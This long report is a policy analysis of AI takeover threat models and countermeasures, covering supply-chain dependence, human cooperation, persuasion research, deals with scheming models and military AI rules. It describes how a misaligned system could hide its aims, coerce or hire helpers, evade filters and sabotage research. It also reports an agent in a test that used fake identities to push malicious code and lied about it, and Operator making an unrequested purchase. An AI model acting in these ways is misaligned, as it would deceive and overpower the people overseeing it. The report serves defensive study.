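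Cotra believes that robots are limited mainly by the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Cotra also sees a second path, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory work and invent small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but suspects it could take decades.

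They also disagree about how easily AI systems could acquire specialists' knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on exactly this kind of knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first.

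Her reply weakens AI Impacts' point about detection. If companies automate mines, factories and power stations for profit, a misaligned system does not need to practise in secret, because its owners will fund the practice and welcome the results.

The number of people an AI system depends on may be a better milestone to watch than full self-sufficiency. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she would like researchers to map the jobs involved and track how the number falls. A system that needed only a few thousand people might get by with volunteers or people it had coerced. Lee agrees that AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining jobs are scattered. A mine in Chile whose machines could do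 99% of the work would still need someone in Chile to do the rest.

Lee's warning sign is a rapid rise in general-purpose humanoid robots. He expects specialized machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest, leaving human workers fewer but still indispensable. Neither forecast comes from a formal model, and Cotra and Lee both say they would change their minds if robots developed faster or slower than they expect. The gap between 10 and 50 years is too wide for a government planning emergency measures to rely on a policy that works only if Lee is right.

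### Living on leftover chips

Another reply to AI Impacts, from online debates about AI risk, is that a system would not have to run the modern supply chain. Suppose everyone dies at once and leaves one AI system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots build more robots from scrap and collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each working set runs another copy of the system. Solar panels can last 30 years, and there may be hundreds of millions of usable chips in homes and data centres. Later, the copies could make new chips by much slower but much simpler methods than today's, because they would not have to compete on cost.

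This scenario answered a critic who had argued that AI systems would need at least centuries to be able to keep producing robots after most takeovers without prior automation. He reasoned that they would have very little computing power and that easily accessible resources would be scarcer. He first responded to the scenario that the grid would collapse within days and stop everything else. Once it was clear the solar panels would work without the grid, he conceded that such a system could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

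Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the assumptions. If chips fail at a constant rate and last L years on average, the share still working after t years is

S(t) = e^(−t/L)

In a hypothetical stock of 100 million chips with an average life of six years, about 3.6%, or 3.6 million, would still work after 20 years. If careful cooling raised the average life to 20 years, about 37 million would. If one chip can run one copy of the system, even 3.6 million chips would provide a workforce the size of a small country's. But if each copy needs 1,000 chips wired together, they could run only 3,600 copies, a tiny staff for rebuilding an industry that now employs tens of millions of people.

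The reply is therefore strongest if AI runs very efficiently and capable robots are already common. It also assumes that the system has already won and nobody is left to sabotage the solar panels. A system planning a takeover would have to weigh this slow and risky recovery against waiting a few years for companies to build what it needs. Waiting is also risky, because people might discover its intentions or a rival system might act first.

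### Strategies that people cannot foresee or detect

The stages so far have consisted of routes that people can describe, but Carlsmith also worries about superhuman strategies. People cannot block a strategy beforehand if they cannot think of it, and watching the system does not help if they cannot recognize the strategy as dangerous. A strategy could defeat only one of these safeguards. For example, a chess player may fail to foresee an opponent's move but see at once that it is a threat.

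What a system can do depends on its capabilities and its environment. Developers could limit the capabilities of a weaker system, for example by removing dangerous knowledge. They can do little of this with a full superintelligence, which is by definition vastly better than people at every cognitive task. They would have to rely mainly on the environment, which ranges from security at the developer's offices to the world's readiness to respond if a system escapes. In principle, a sufficiently well-protected environment could contain even a superintelligence. But someone would have to anticipate or recognize strategies beyond human ability, and Carlsmith concludes that this would take reviewers and planners of superhuman quality.

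Such help is hard to find in a form that people can trust. Carlsmith calls labour "trusted" if one can assume that its provider is not secretly working against the safeguards. This includes labour from people and from weak models such as GPT-4, but not from a second copy of the system under review, because the two might collude. People and many weaker or narrower AI systems might together be able to judge work that none of them could judge alone. If that fails, developers could use an untrusted reviewer and plant deliberately bad outputs to see whether it reports them, restrict its communication with the system, or reword the outputs so that hidden signals are lost. Carlsmith thinks these methods have some promise for weaker systems, but the situation looks "pretty rough" to him for superintelligent ones.

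He would therefore concentrate on systems that cannot overpower humanity, given the safeguards in place, but can still do a lot of useful work, including on safety. These systems may be far better than people at some things, so they could still find a few plans that nobody recognizes. He argues that people will probably also need a mature science of controlling AI systems' goals by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence.

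The problem affects some laws more than others. A rule against a particular fraud works only if somebody has thought of that fraud. A limit on something that every plan requires, such as large amounts of computing power, takes less foresight because it can block plans nobody has imagined. A superintelligence may still get around the limit by influencing the people who guard the computers in ways they do not notice.

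### Unbeatable systems and careless institutions

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think no institution could contain a misaligned superintelligence once it existed. To them, it makes little difference whether critics can name the route it would take, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. They still rely on institutions for prevention, since their remedy is an international agreement not to build such systems.

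The need for supply chains partly answers the arguments for sudden takeover. Even a superb planner could not build a chip factory instantly, because concrete takes time to set and experiments take time to finish. But the delay only helps if people use it, and a superintelligence could hide its intentions by being helpful in the meantime. The arguments are much less convincing for systems only somewhat more capable than people, because such systems may fail, leave evidence and have to depend on workers who can refuse.

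*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that vastly superior systems are dangerous but argues that people might lose to much weaker ones first. It notes that most takeover stories pit a brilliant AI against a reasonably competent civilization. In its alternative, a moderately superhuman system works towards a catastrophe slowly and partly in public, with willing human helpers. Some people object but have no power, and the people in charge are busy or have decided that the alarm is exaggerated. Other scenarios include a minister who orders a company to switch off its safety filters, and companies that reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2%.

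The post cites several embarrassing incidents as evidence. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a signal meant to discourage sexually explicit text, so training made the model produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. These cases show that experts make elementary mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would behave once people had started to die.

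If the post is right, the common view of sociotechnical measures needs amending, because security rules, incident reporting and a clear power to shut the system down would work against a system that ordinary competence could stop. But the carelessness that makes these measures useful also makes people likely to neglect them, so rules that take effect automatically would be more useful than rules that depend on an alert official.

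A commenter under the post doubted that a moderate system would kill everyone. AI development relies on many things working at once, and a wide range of disasters would close chip factories or research laboratories while leaving human survivors. The system's dependence on people would then end its progress, even though nobody had planned to stop it.

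## Human cooperation: what people and institutions can refuse or offer

People can stop an AI system that depends on them by refusing to help it. They could easily refuse if they knew it was seizing power, but a sensible system would hide that purpose and ask for something ordinary, such as a signature on a delivery note. How much refusal helps therefore depends on how the system asks and on whether people can tell what they are helping with.

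### Six ways to get human help

| Route | Would helpers know whom they serve? | What makes refusal more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Often not, since a job advert describes only the task | Other income; employers who must identify themselves |
| Persuasion | Possibly, if they come to agree with the system | Time to think; information from other sources |
| Deception | No | Independent checks on who is asking |
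| Threats | They know that someone is coercing them, but perhaps not who | Protection; a safe place to report the threat |
| Orders through a real chain of command | Usually not, and their superior may not know either | A right to question what the order is for |
| Alliance with people who want power | Yes | Rivals, courts, and doubt that the system will keep its word |

Most of these routes work on honest people. Someone who would refuse to help a rogue AI may still deliver a parcel for one without knowing it. A survey of people's willingness to help such a system would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many would end up doing so.

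An order that comes through a real chain of command is especially difficult to refuse. Suppose an AI system drafts a hospital director's weekly instructions, including an order for a pharmacist to change suppliers, and the director signs them after a quick look. The order is genuine, so checking its origin would confirm it, and the pharmacist could object only to its content.

A human ally knows exactly what the AI system is doing and wants it to succeed. An ambitious minister, for example, might lend the system legal authority in return for help against rivals. The minister might still hesitate for fear that the system would discard them once it no longer needed a figurehead. Officials who refuse to carry out unlawful orders would also make the alliance less useful to both sides.

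### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without learning which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

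The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best of the selected groups could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
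| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. Limiting the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed worked much better and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

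The likely reason is the amount of information the AI provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An office that accepted requests only on a short form and replied the next day might remove much of the AI's advantage, though the AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

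The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Giving away part of a pound is very different from betraying an employer. The participants also didn't know their persuaders, had agreed to take part, and weren't risking their jobs. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders, or any effect on donations.

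This fading would matter more to plans that depend on lasting cooperation. A system that needs one signature today loses nothing if the signatory later regrets it, but one that needs a maintenance crew to stay loyal for five years would have to keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### The maintainer who refused

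The July 2026 incident at AISI involved people who had not volunteered to take part. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which required a maintainer's approval. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. After a user of GitHub, which hosted the project, publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed the malicious part was an accident. According to The Record, it then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

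A maintainer can refuse bad code without knowing who sent it, because checking code is part of the job. People can therefore sometimes resist an AI system without recognizing it as one. But AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, describes it as uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real people, but the maintainer faced the same pressure regardless.

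### Hiring strangers

Deceiving a maintainer takes effort, but an agent that needs a simple errand done can advertise for someone to do it. RentAHuman.ai opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, about a third, through channels built for programs. A human may have been directing some of that software, and bots may have posted some of the listings that came through the ordinary website.

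The median pay was $25 per worker. Some listings were for abusive tasks, such as opening accounts under false pretences, impersonating someone or getting around login checks. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from software, so applicants could not reliably tell whether a person or software was hiring them.

The listings drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, but only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer were filled. One sentence of the study says that 295 of the 303 listings were filled or partly filled, but its breakdown shows that the figure counts individual places. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but never received a reply or any money.

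The evidence suggests that an agent could easily find people for small, harmless-looking jobs, but it does not show that the same people would do something obviously dangerous. It also covers only one site, two weeks after the site opened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for replication on other platforms and over time before anyone generalizes.

Better screening would help somewhat. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the listings with one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling those same listings, so the rules may do worse on new ones. An agent could also get past a filter that checks each listing separately by splitting a job into innocent parts. For example, it might hire one worker to photograph an entrance, another to collect a parcel and a third to leave it at the door.

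### What institutions can withhold

Institutions can make refusal routine, so that it depends less on one alert person. A notary can refuse to sign until the person concerned appears in the office. A data centre can refuse entry to visitors unless a known employee has arranged the visit. A repair company can refuse to work for a customer it cannot identify. A supplier can require new customers to pay before delivery, so that they cannot build a large operation on credit. Staff at any of these institutions can also decline to follow an order until they have verified where it came from.

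Refusals like these work best when the institution controls something with few substitutes. If one supplier refuses credit, a competitor may offer it, but a refusal by the only company that knows how to repair a particular machine is much harder to work around.

Four procedures could help staff to refuse when it matters.

**Two-person approval** requires two people to agree to an action separately. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, after the AISI incident, security specialists warned about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. A second approver adds little if both read the same misleading summary. In the incident, the agent used carefully timed endorsements to try to make one source look like several independent ones. Both approvers should therefore be people the organization already knows, and each should examine the original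 material before hearing the other's view.

**Call-back verification** means that when staff receive a request, they end the conversation and call the supposed sender on a number they already had. This works well against a forged email or a cloned voice. It fails when the real superior has been deceived, as in the hospital example, because the director would confirm the order. It also fails if the AI system can edit the staff directory.

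**Protected refusal** means that an employer may not punish someone who declines a suspicious order in good faith. It matters most when staff face threats or orders from above and may have doubts but fear for their jobs. A written rule will not reassure people who have seen a colleague lose a promotion after speaking up. The protection also doesn't help when staff have no suspicions, and an employer who finds refusals inconvenient may automate the job.

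**Training staff to report odd requests** can produce too many reports. Suppose one request in 100,000 is part of an AI system's plot, and staff report 90% of such requests and 1% of ordinary ones (all invented figures). A million requests would then produce nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, and the people reading the reports may soon stop paying attention. Training people to spot lies may not help much either. In the persuasion experiments, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Teaching staff which requests always need a check, such as those for passwords, payments or access, may be more practical.

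### Whether a few helpers are enough

A serious objection to relying on human refusal is that a takeover might need only a few helpers out of billions of people. Each person is a separate route, so the earlier formula for independent routes applies. When any helper will do, the average person's resistance hardly matters. Suppose that each person would agree with a probability of one in a thousand and the system can approach 10,000 people. The probability that it finds at least one helper is 99.995%, and a campaign that halved everyone's probability of agreeing would lower this only to 99.3%.

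The calculation changes when only certain people can give a misaligned AI the help it needs. Suppose three employees can each open a secure system. Two would each agree to open it for the AI with probability 0.001, but the third is deeply in debt and would agree with probability 0.2. The AI's chance of finding a helper is about 20%, nearly all of it because of the third employee, so extra training for the other two would barely reduce it. If opening the system required any two of the three to act together, the chance would fall to about 0.04%, provided that their decisions were independent.

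Reporting also weakens the objection. Suppose the system approaches people one at a time and must give up as soon as somebody reports it. If each person agrees with probability a and reports with probability r, its chance of finding a helper before it is exposed is

P(helper before report) = a ÷ (a + r)

With a at 0.001 and r at 0.01, this comes to about 9%, however many people the system can approach. The average person's willingness to report therefore matters a great deal, even when their willingness to refuse does not. The weakest assumption is that a report ends the attempt. The agent in AISI's test considered adopting a new identity after someone challenged it, and a system could also approach thousands of people at once, before anyone responded.

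Defenders of refusal reply that some tasks need thousands of people for years, which is most plausible for keeping power stations and chip factories running. A large workforce is also hard to keep quiet. If 1,000 people worked on a secret project for five years and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of exposing it, the chance that nobody did would be under 1%.

But people can expose only what they understand. A technician in a chip factory sees nothing suspicious in an order for more chips. If the work looked normal and the yearly chance were one in 100,000, the project would stay secret with a probability of about 95%. The need for many workers gives people strong leverage once they know what is happening, because they can strike, but it may not help them find out. It also offers little protection at stages that require only a password or an open door.

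The reply also depends on people still doing the jobs in question. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes the path to catastrophe he considers most likely. Before anything goes wrong, AI systems already run factories, data centres and most investment firms, and they do most of the monitoring and even law enforcement. He thinks that if all those systems tried to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. Few people would still have jobs in which refusing to cooperate could stop them.

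### Deals with early misaligned systems

People can also give an AI system a reason to cooperate. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny et al., Redwood Research, 2025) considers how, using a hypothetical model in 2028 that secretly wants power but knows a takeover attempt would fail. The model does most of its work properly but sabotages research that might expose it. Its developers never find out, so they are less careful than they should be with a later, stronger model, which takes over.

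A deal with the first model might have prevented this. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report security weaknesses. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept the agreement.

Stastny and colleagues focus on "early" systems, which they define as having no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Better models will soon replace such a system. For it to benefit from sabotage, a successor would have to take over and then choose to promote the old system's goals. If, for illustration, each step had a 10% chance, the old system's chance of benefiting would be 1%, so a modest offer from people might look better.

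The system would need to believe the offer, though. It cannot sue anyone who breaks a promise, and its developer controls most of what it sees. Carlsmith points out that safety researchers place models in fake situations, and that some people have already made models false offers. A genuine offer may therefore look like another test. He suggests that developers build a record of honesty and keep one communication channel that nobody ever uses to deceive the system. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon, so that the system would not have to trust long-term human promises.

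Developers would also have to decide what to offer, since they may not know what the system values. Computing power would be useful for many goals, but it could make the system more dangerous. A harmless model might claim to be misaligned to get the reward. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding only information they can verify, such as a security flaw that engineers can find once they know where to look.

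The reward needed to secure cooperation rises quickly with the system's power. In the earlier invented example, an attempt to seize power with a 60% chance of success was worth 40 points to the system, and ordinary cooperation was worth 20. Offering another 30 points for cooperation would change the system's decision if it estimated an 80% chance that people would deliver the reward, since cooperation would then be worth 20 + (0.8 × 30) = 44. If it estimated only a 50% chance, cooperation would be worth 35 and the system would still prefer to attempt to seize power.

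If the system is instead 95% likely to succeed and the payoffs are the same, an attempt is worth 92.5 points. A promise that the system only half believes would then have to be worth more than 145 points, which people could not provide because it exceeds the 100 points the system would get from taking over. Carlsmith therefore considers rewards most promising for weaker systems, and easier to provide when a system's wants are limited or short-term.

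### Property and contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the lawyer Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose a broader arrangement in which capable AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Their reason is human safety, whether or not AI systems have feelings.

They see the current legal position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI company owns its systems and has good reason to switch off or retrain any that are misaligned. A misaligned system that expects this has reason to resist. Threats of punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

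They think a law against switching AI systems off would not solve the problem, because people could not credibly promise to keep it as AI became more capable. They expect contracts to work better, because trade consists of many small exchanges that benefit both sides. For example, people might provide computing power and receive a new medicine. An attack would end all future trade. Fines would also begin to deter AI systems, because they would have something to lose.

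The proposal requires people to have something worth selling even when AI systems are better at everything. The usual argument that they would is based on *comparative advantage*, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. Suppose an AI system can use an hour of computing time either to do research worth 100 units or to manage the repair of ten servers, so it gives up 10 units of research for each server. If a person will do the repair for 2 units, the system saves 8 by hiring them, however slow they are.

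The argument fails if the system's scarcest resource is something that people need to stay alive. A system short of electricity, for example, might gain more by taking the power that keeps people warm than by trading with them. The argument also fails if people can do nothing that saves the system valuable time.

Property rights would also give AI systems money to hire human helpers. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful system might use its earnings to become far more powerful. They suggest pairing these rights with duties, such as bans on self-improvement without human oversight and on investing in weapons or political influence. They also think that rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would probably make people less safe. In their model, a moderately powerful system without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so granting rights could at worst delay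 conflict. This conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If many such systems would have stayed peaceful without rights, giving them money could create a new danger.

Even in the model, rights do not guarantee peace. Each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, but does better by attacking first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would signal peaceful intentions.

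A dominant AI system would have little use for human cooperation. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the cost of conflict with a war that destroys 20% of all resources, in which each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the system instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting, which would leave people at most about 7% in a peaceful settlement. If it could win at almost no cost and needed no human labour, even that share would disappear. Salib and Goldstein argue that only an extraordinarily powerful system would reach that point, but people's bargaining position would become very weak well before then.

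## Keeping AI out of military command, critical infrastructure and financial systems

An AI system that already controls a power station could sabotage it without persuading an engineer or hiring a stranger to help. People's ability to stop sabotage by refusing to help therefore depends partly on how much control they have already given to AI systems. One way to keep that ability is never to connect AI systems to weapons, electricity grids or payment networks. A system without access would have to break in first, which takes time and may set off an alarm.

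### Four levels of delegated authority

An organization can give an AI system a little authority or a great deal. The table uses a bank's payments office as an example.

| Level | How a payment happens | What a misaligned system would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not deployed | Staff check and send it | Break in |
| Advises only | The AI recommends; a clerk decides and sends it | Mislead the clerk |
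| Acts with approval | The AI prepares it and sends it once a clerk agrees | Get agreement without real scrutiny |
| Acts alone | The AI sends it; a clerk may be watching | Finish before anyone reacts |

A person makes the final decision both when an AI gives advice and when it prepares an action for approval, but approval can take less attention. A clerk who enters a payment herself must at least look at the amount and the recipient, whereas she can approve a prepared payment without reading it.

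### How approval becomes routine

Requiring human approval of an AI system's actions protects people only if the approver has time to examine each request and is willing to refuse it. An operator who receives 40 requests in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each. If the system takes on more work and sends her 960, she has 30 seconds for each, which is too little time to examine them, even though the written rule still requires her approval.

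People also learn to stop checking a reliable system. Suppose it makes one mistake in 2,000 requests and a proper check takes five minutes (both figures are invented). The operator will spend about 167 hours, or four working weeks, checking for every mistake she finds. A colleague who approves everything will get the same results on most days and finish earlier. A misaligned system could behave perfectly until operators stopped checking, then make its harmful request at the busiest moment of the day.

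Management can have good reasons for adding to the pressure to approve requests. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to speed up approvals of anti-drone equipment and to treat delay as a risk in itself. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must supply a signed explanation. The memo covers decisions to put equipment into service, not requests from AI systems. If an organization applied the same rule to AI requests, its staff could approve one with a click but would have to sign an explanation for each rejection.

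An organization can slow this decline by limiting how many requests each person receives and by treating silence as refusal. It can also test its reviewers, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A bank could add bad payments to the queue. If reviewers approved most of them, the bank should assume that its AI system was in effect acting alone.

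The approval step also has to be outside the AI system's control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before making purchases. A payment service that required the user's own confirmation before releasing money would have stopped the purchase, regardless of what the agent had learned.

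### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. They point out that researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how advanced those capabilities would have to be. They therefore propose that policymakers start with three things outside the model.

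A system's *deployment context* is where it works and what it does there. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. An *affordance* is a resource or channel in a system's surroundings through which it can act, such as an email account. A *permission* authorizes the system to use an affordance in a particular way. For example, an agent with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

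To see how the procedure works, imagine an agent that decides each afternoon which power stations a regional grid will use the next day.

The company first asks whether the deployment context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could cause severe harm and spread before people had time to respond. A power grid meets both conditions. The company then traces how a failure could spread to other systems. Water pumps and phone masts need electricity. The equipment that moves gas to gas-fired power stations may need it too, in which case a blackout could cut off the fuel needed to restore power. A test team should try to cause such a failure through the agent. If the risk still looks too high, the company should not deploy the agent.

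**Affordances.** For each one, the company asks whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible.

| Affordance | Needed? | What else it would allow | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and demand data | Yes | Little | Read only |
| Planning software | Yes | Changing other programs, if it can run any code | Approved software on an isolated machine |
| Messages to power stations | Possibly | Telling a station to shut down | Drafts for a person to send |
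| The grid's control network | No | Cutting off a city | None |
| The internet | No | Renting computers, contacting outsiders | None |

**Permissions.** The company gives the agent only the permissions it needs, and weighs the benefit of each extra one against the oversight people would lose. Suppose tomorrow's peak demand will be 10,000 megawatts, and a separate program rejects any schedule that leaves less than 1,000 megawatts to spare. The agent could still waste money, but it could not simply schedule a shortage. The demand forecast has to come from another source. Otherwise the agent could forecast 8,500 megawatts, schedule 9,500, pass the check and leave the region 500 megawatts short.

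Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems may manipulate people into granting them more affordances and permissions. The agent might say that it could cut fuel costs by 2% if allowed to message power stations directly. That could well be true, so the decision should go to someone who understands the danger and whose bonus does not depend on fuel costs. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the whole review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

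### The state of vulnerability

Suppose the company later builds many wind farms. Their output changes from minute to minute, so the company lets the agent adjust the schedule every five minutes. Nobody can properly review 288 schedules a day, so it also drops the approval step. Each of the company's decisions is reasonable, but the agent now acts without human approval on a system that millions of people need.

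Stix and colleagues argue that many such decisions eventually lead to a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and authority to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of their work, describes two ways to reach this state. People may hand over access deliberately, as the grid company did, or an AI system may exploit weaknesses to expand its own access.

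Stix and colleagues argue that once society is in this state, most paths eventually lead to a loss of control. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities. Its force depends on whether the danger falls over time. As an invented example, if the chance of a disaster were 2% every year, the total chance would reach about 45% over 30 years. If better safeguards instead halved the yearly chance each year, the total would never exceed about 4%. Stix and colleagues expect pressure towards greater danger, because AI systems will become more capable and their owners will gain more by giving them greater freedom.

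They advise avoiding or delaying the state of vulnerability or, failing that, using testing, monitoring and emergency plans to keep the trigger from causing a disaster. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should call for an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. The grid company would therefore need to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without the agent, and have them practise doing it.

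### Military command

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a complete ban. Stix and colleagues would reject direct AI control of them whatever the benefits or safeguards. Governments have moved towards that position, though not in a form a court could easily enforce. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. Neither text prevents AI from analysing warnings of an attack or recommending a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on that analysis and advice.

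For other weapons, the main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when they use force. The directive does not define what is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot. The department kept the phrase from the earlier version, and the American think tank CNAS (2023) noted that it had been central to the US position in United Nations talks.

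The directive says three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. It exempts several kinds of system from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons fire only at objects such as missiles. A delay in responding to such an attack could kill the people the weapon protects.

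The directive's exclusions matter more for misaligned AI. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that plans a campaign or recommends targets without firing anything. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the US has no government-wide policy for uses such as border control.

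The rules are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days, so the 2023 text may no longer be a reliable guide. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Of the four levels, this corresponds to AI acting alone while a person watches. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

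AI could also affect weapons through their software, since a model with no access to a missile might still write part of the missile's code. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 partly addresses this risk. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, people must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. This protection depends on reviewers keeping up with the volume of code.

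#### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

A company that supplies AI can also restrict its use. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by designating the company a supply chain risk. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September.

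The majority was concerned about reliability. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude would fail to engage when needed, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and that it did not fit an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. In August, a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court to review the September ruling.

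The June memorandum makes limits set by suppliers still harder to maintain. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system troops depend on. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

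This could both reduce and increase the risk from misaligned AI. It would be harder for a misaligned system that had gained control of a developer's internal systems to sabotage the armed forces from there. But the developer could no longer switch off a model it had found to be dangerous. The memorandum does require military AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct it, so the military, rather than the developer, would be able to stop a faulty system.

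### Critical infrastructure

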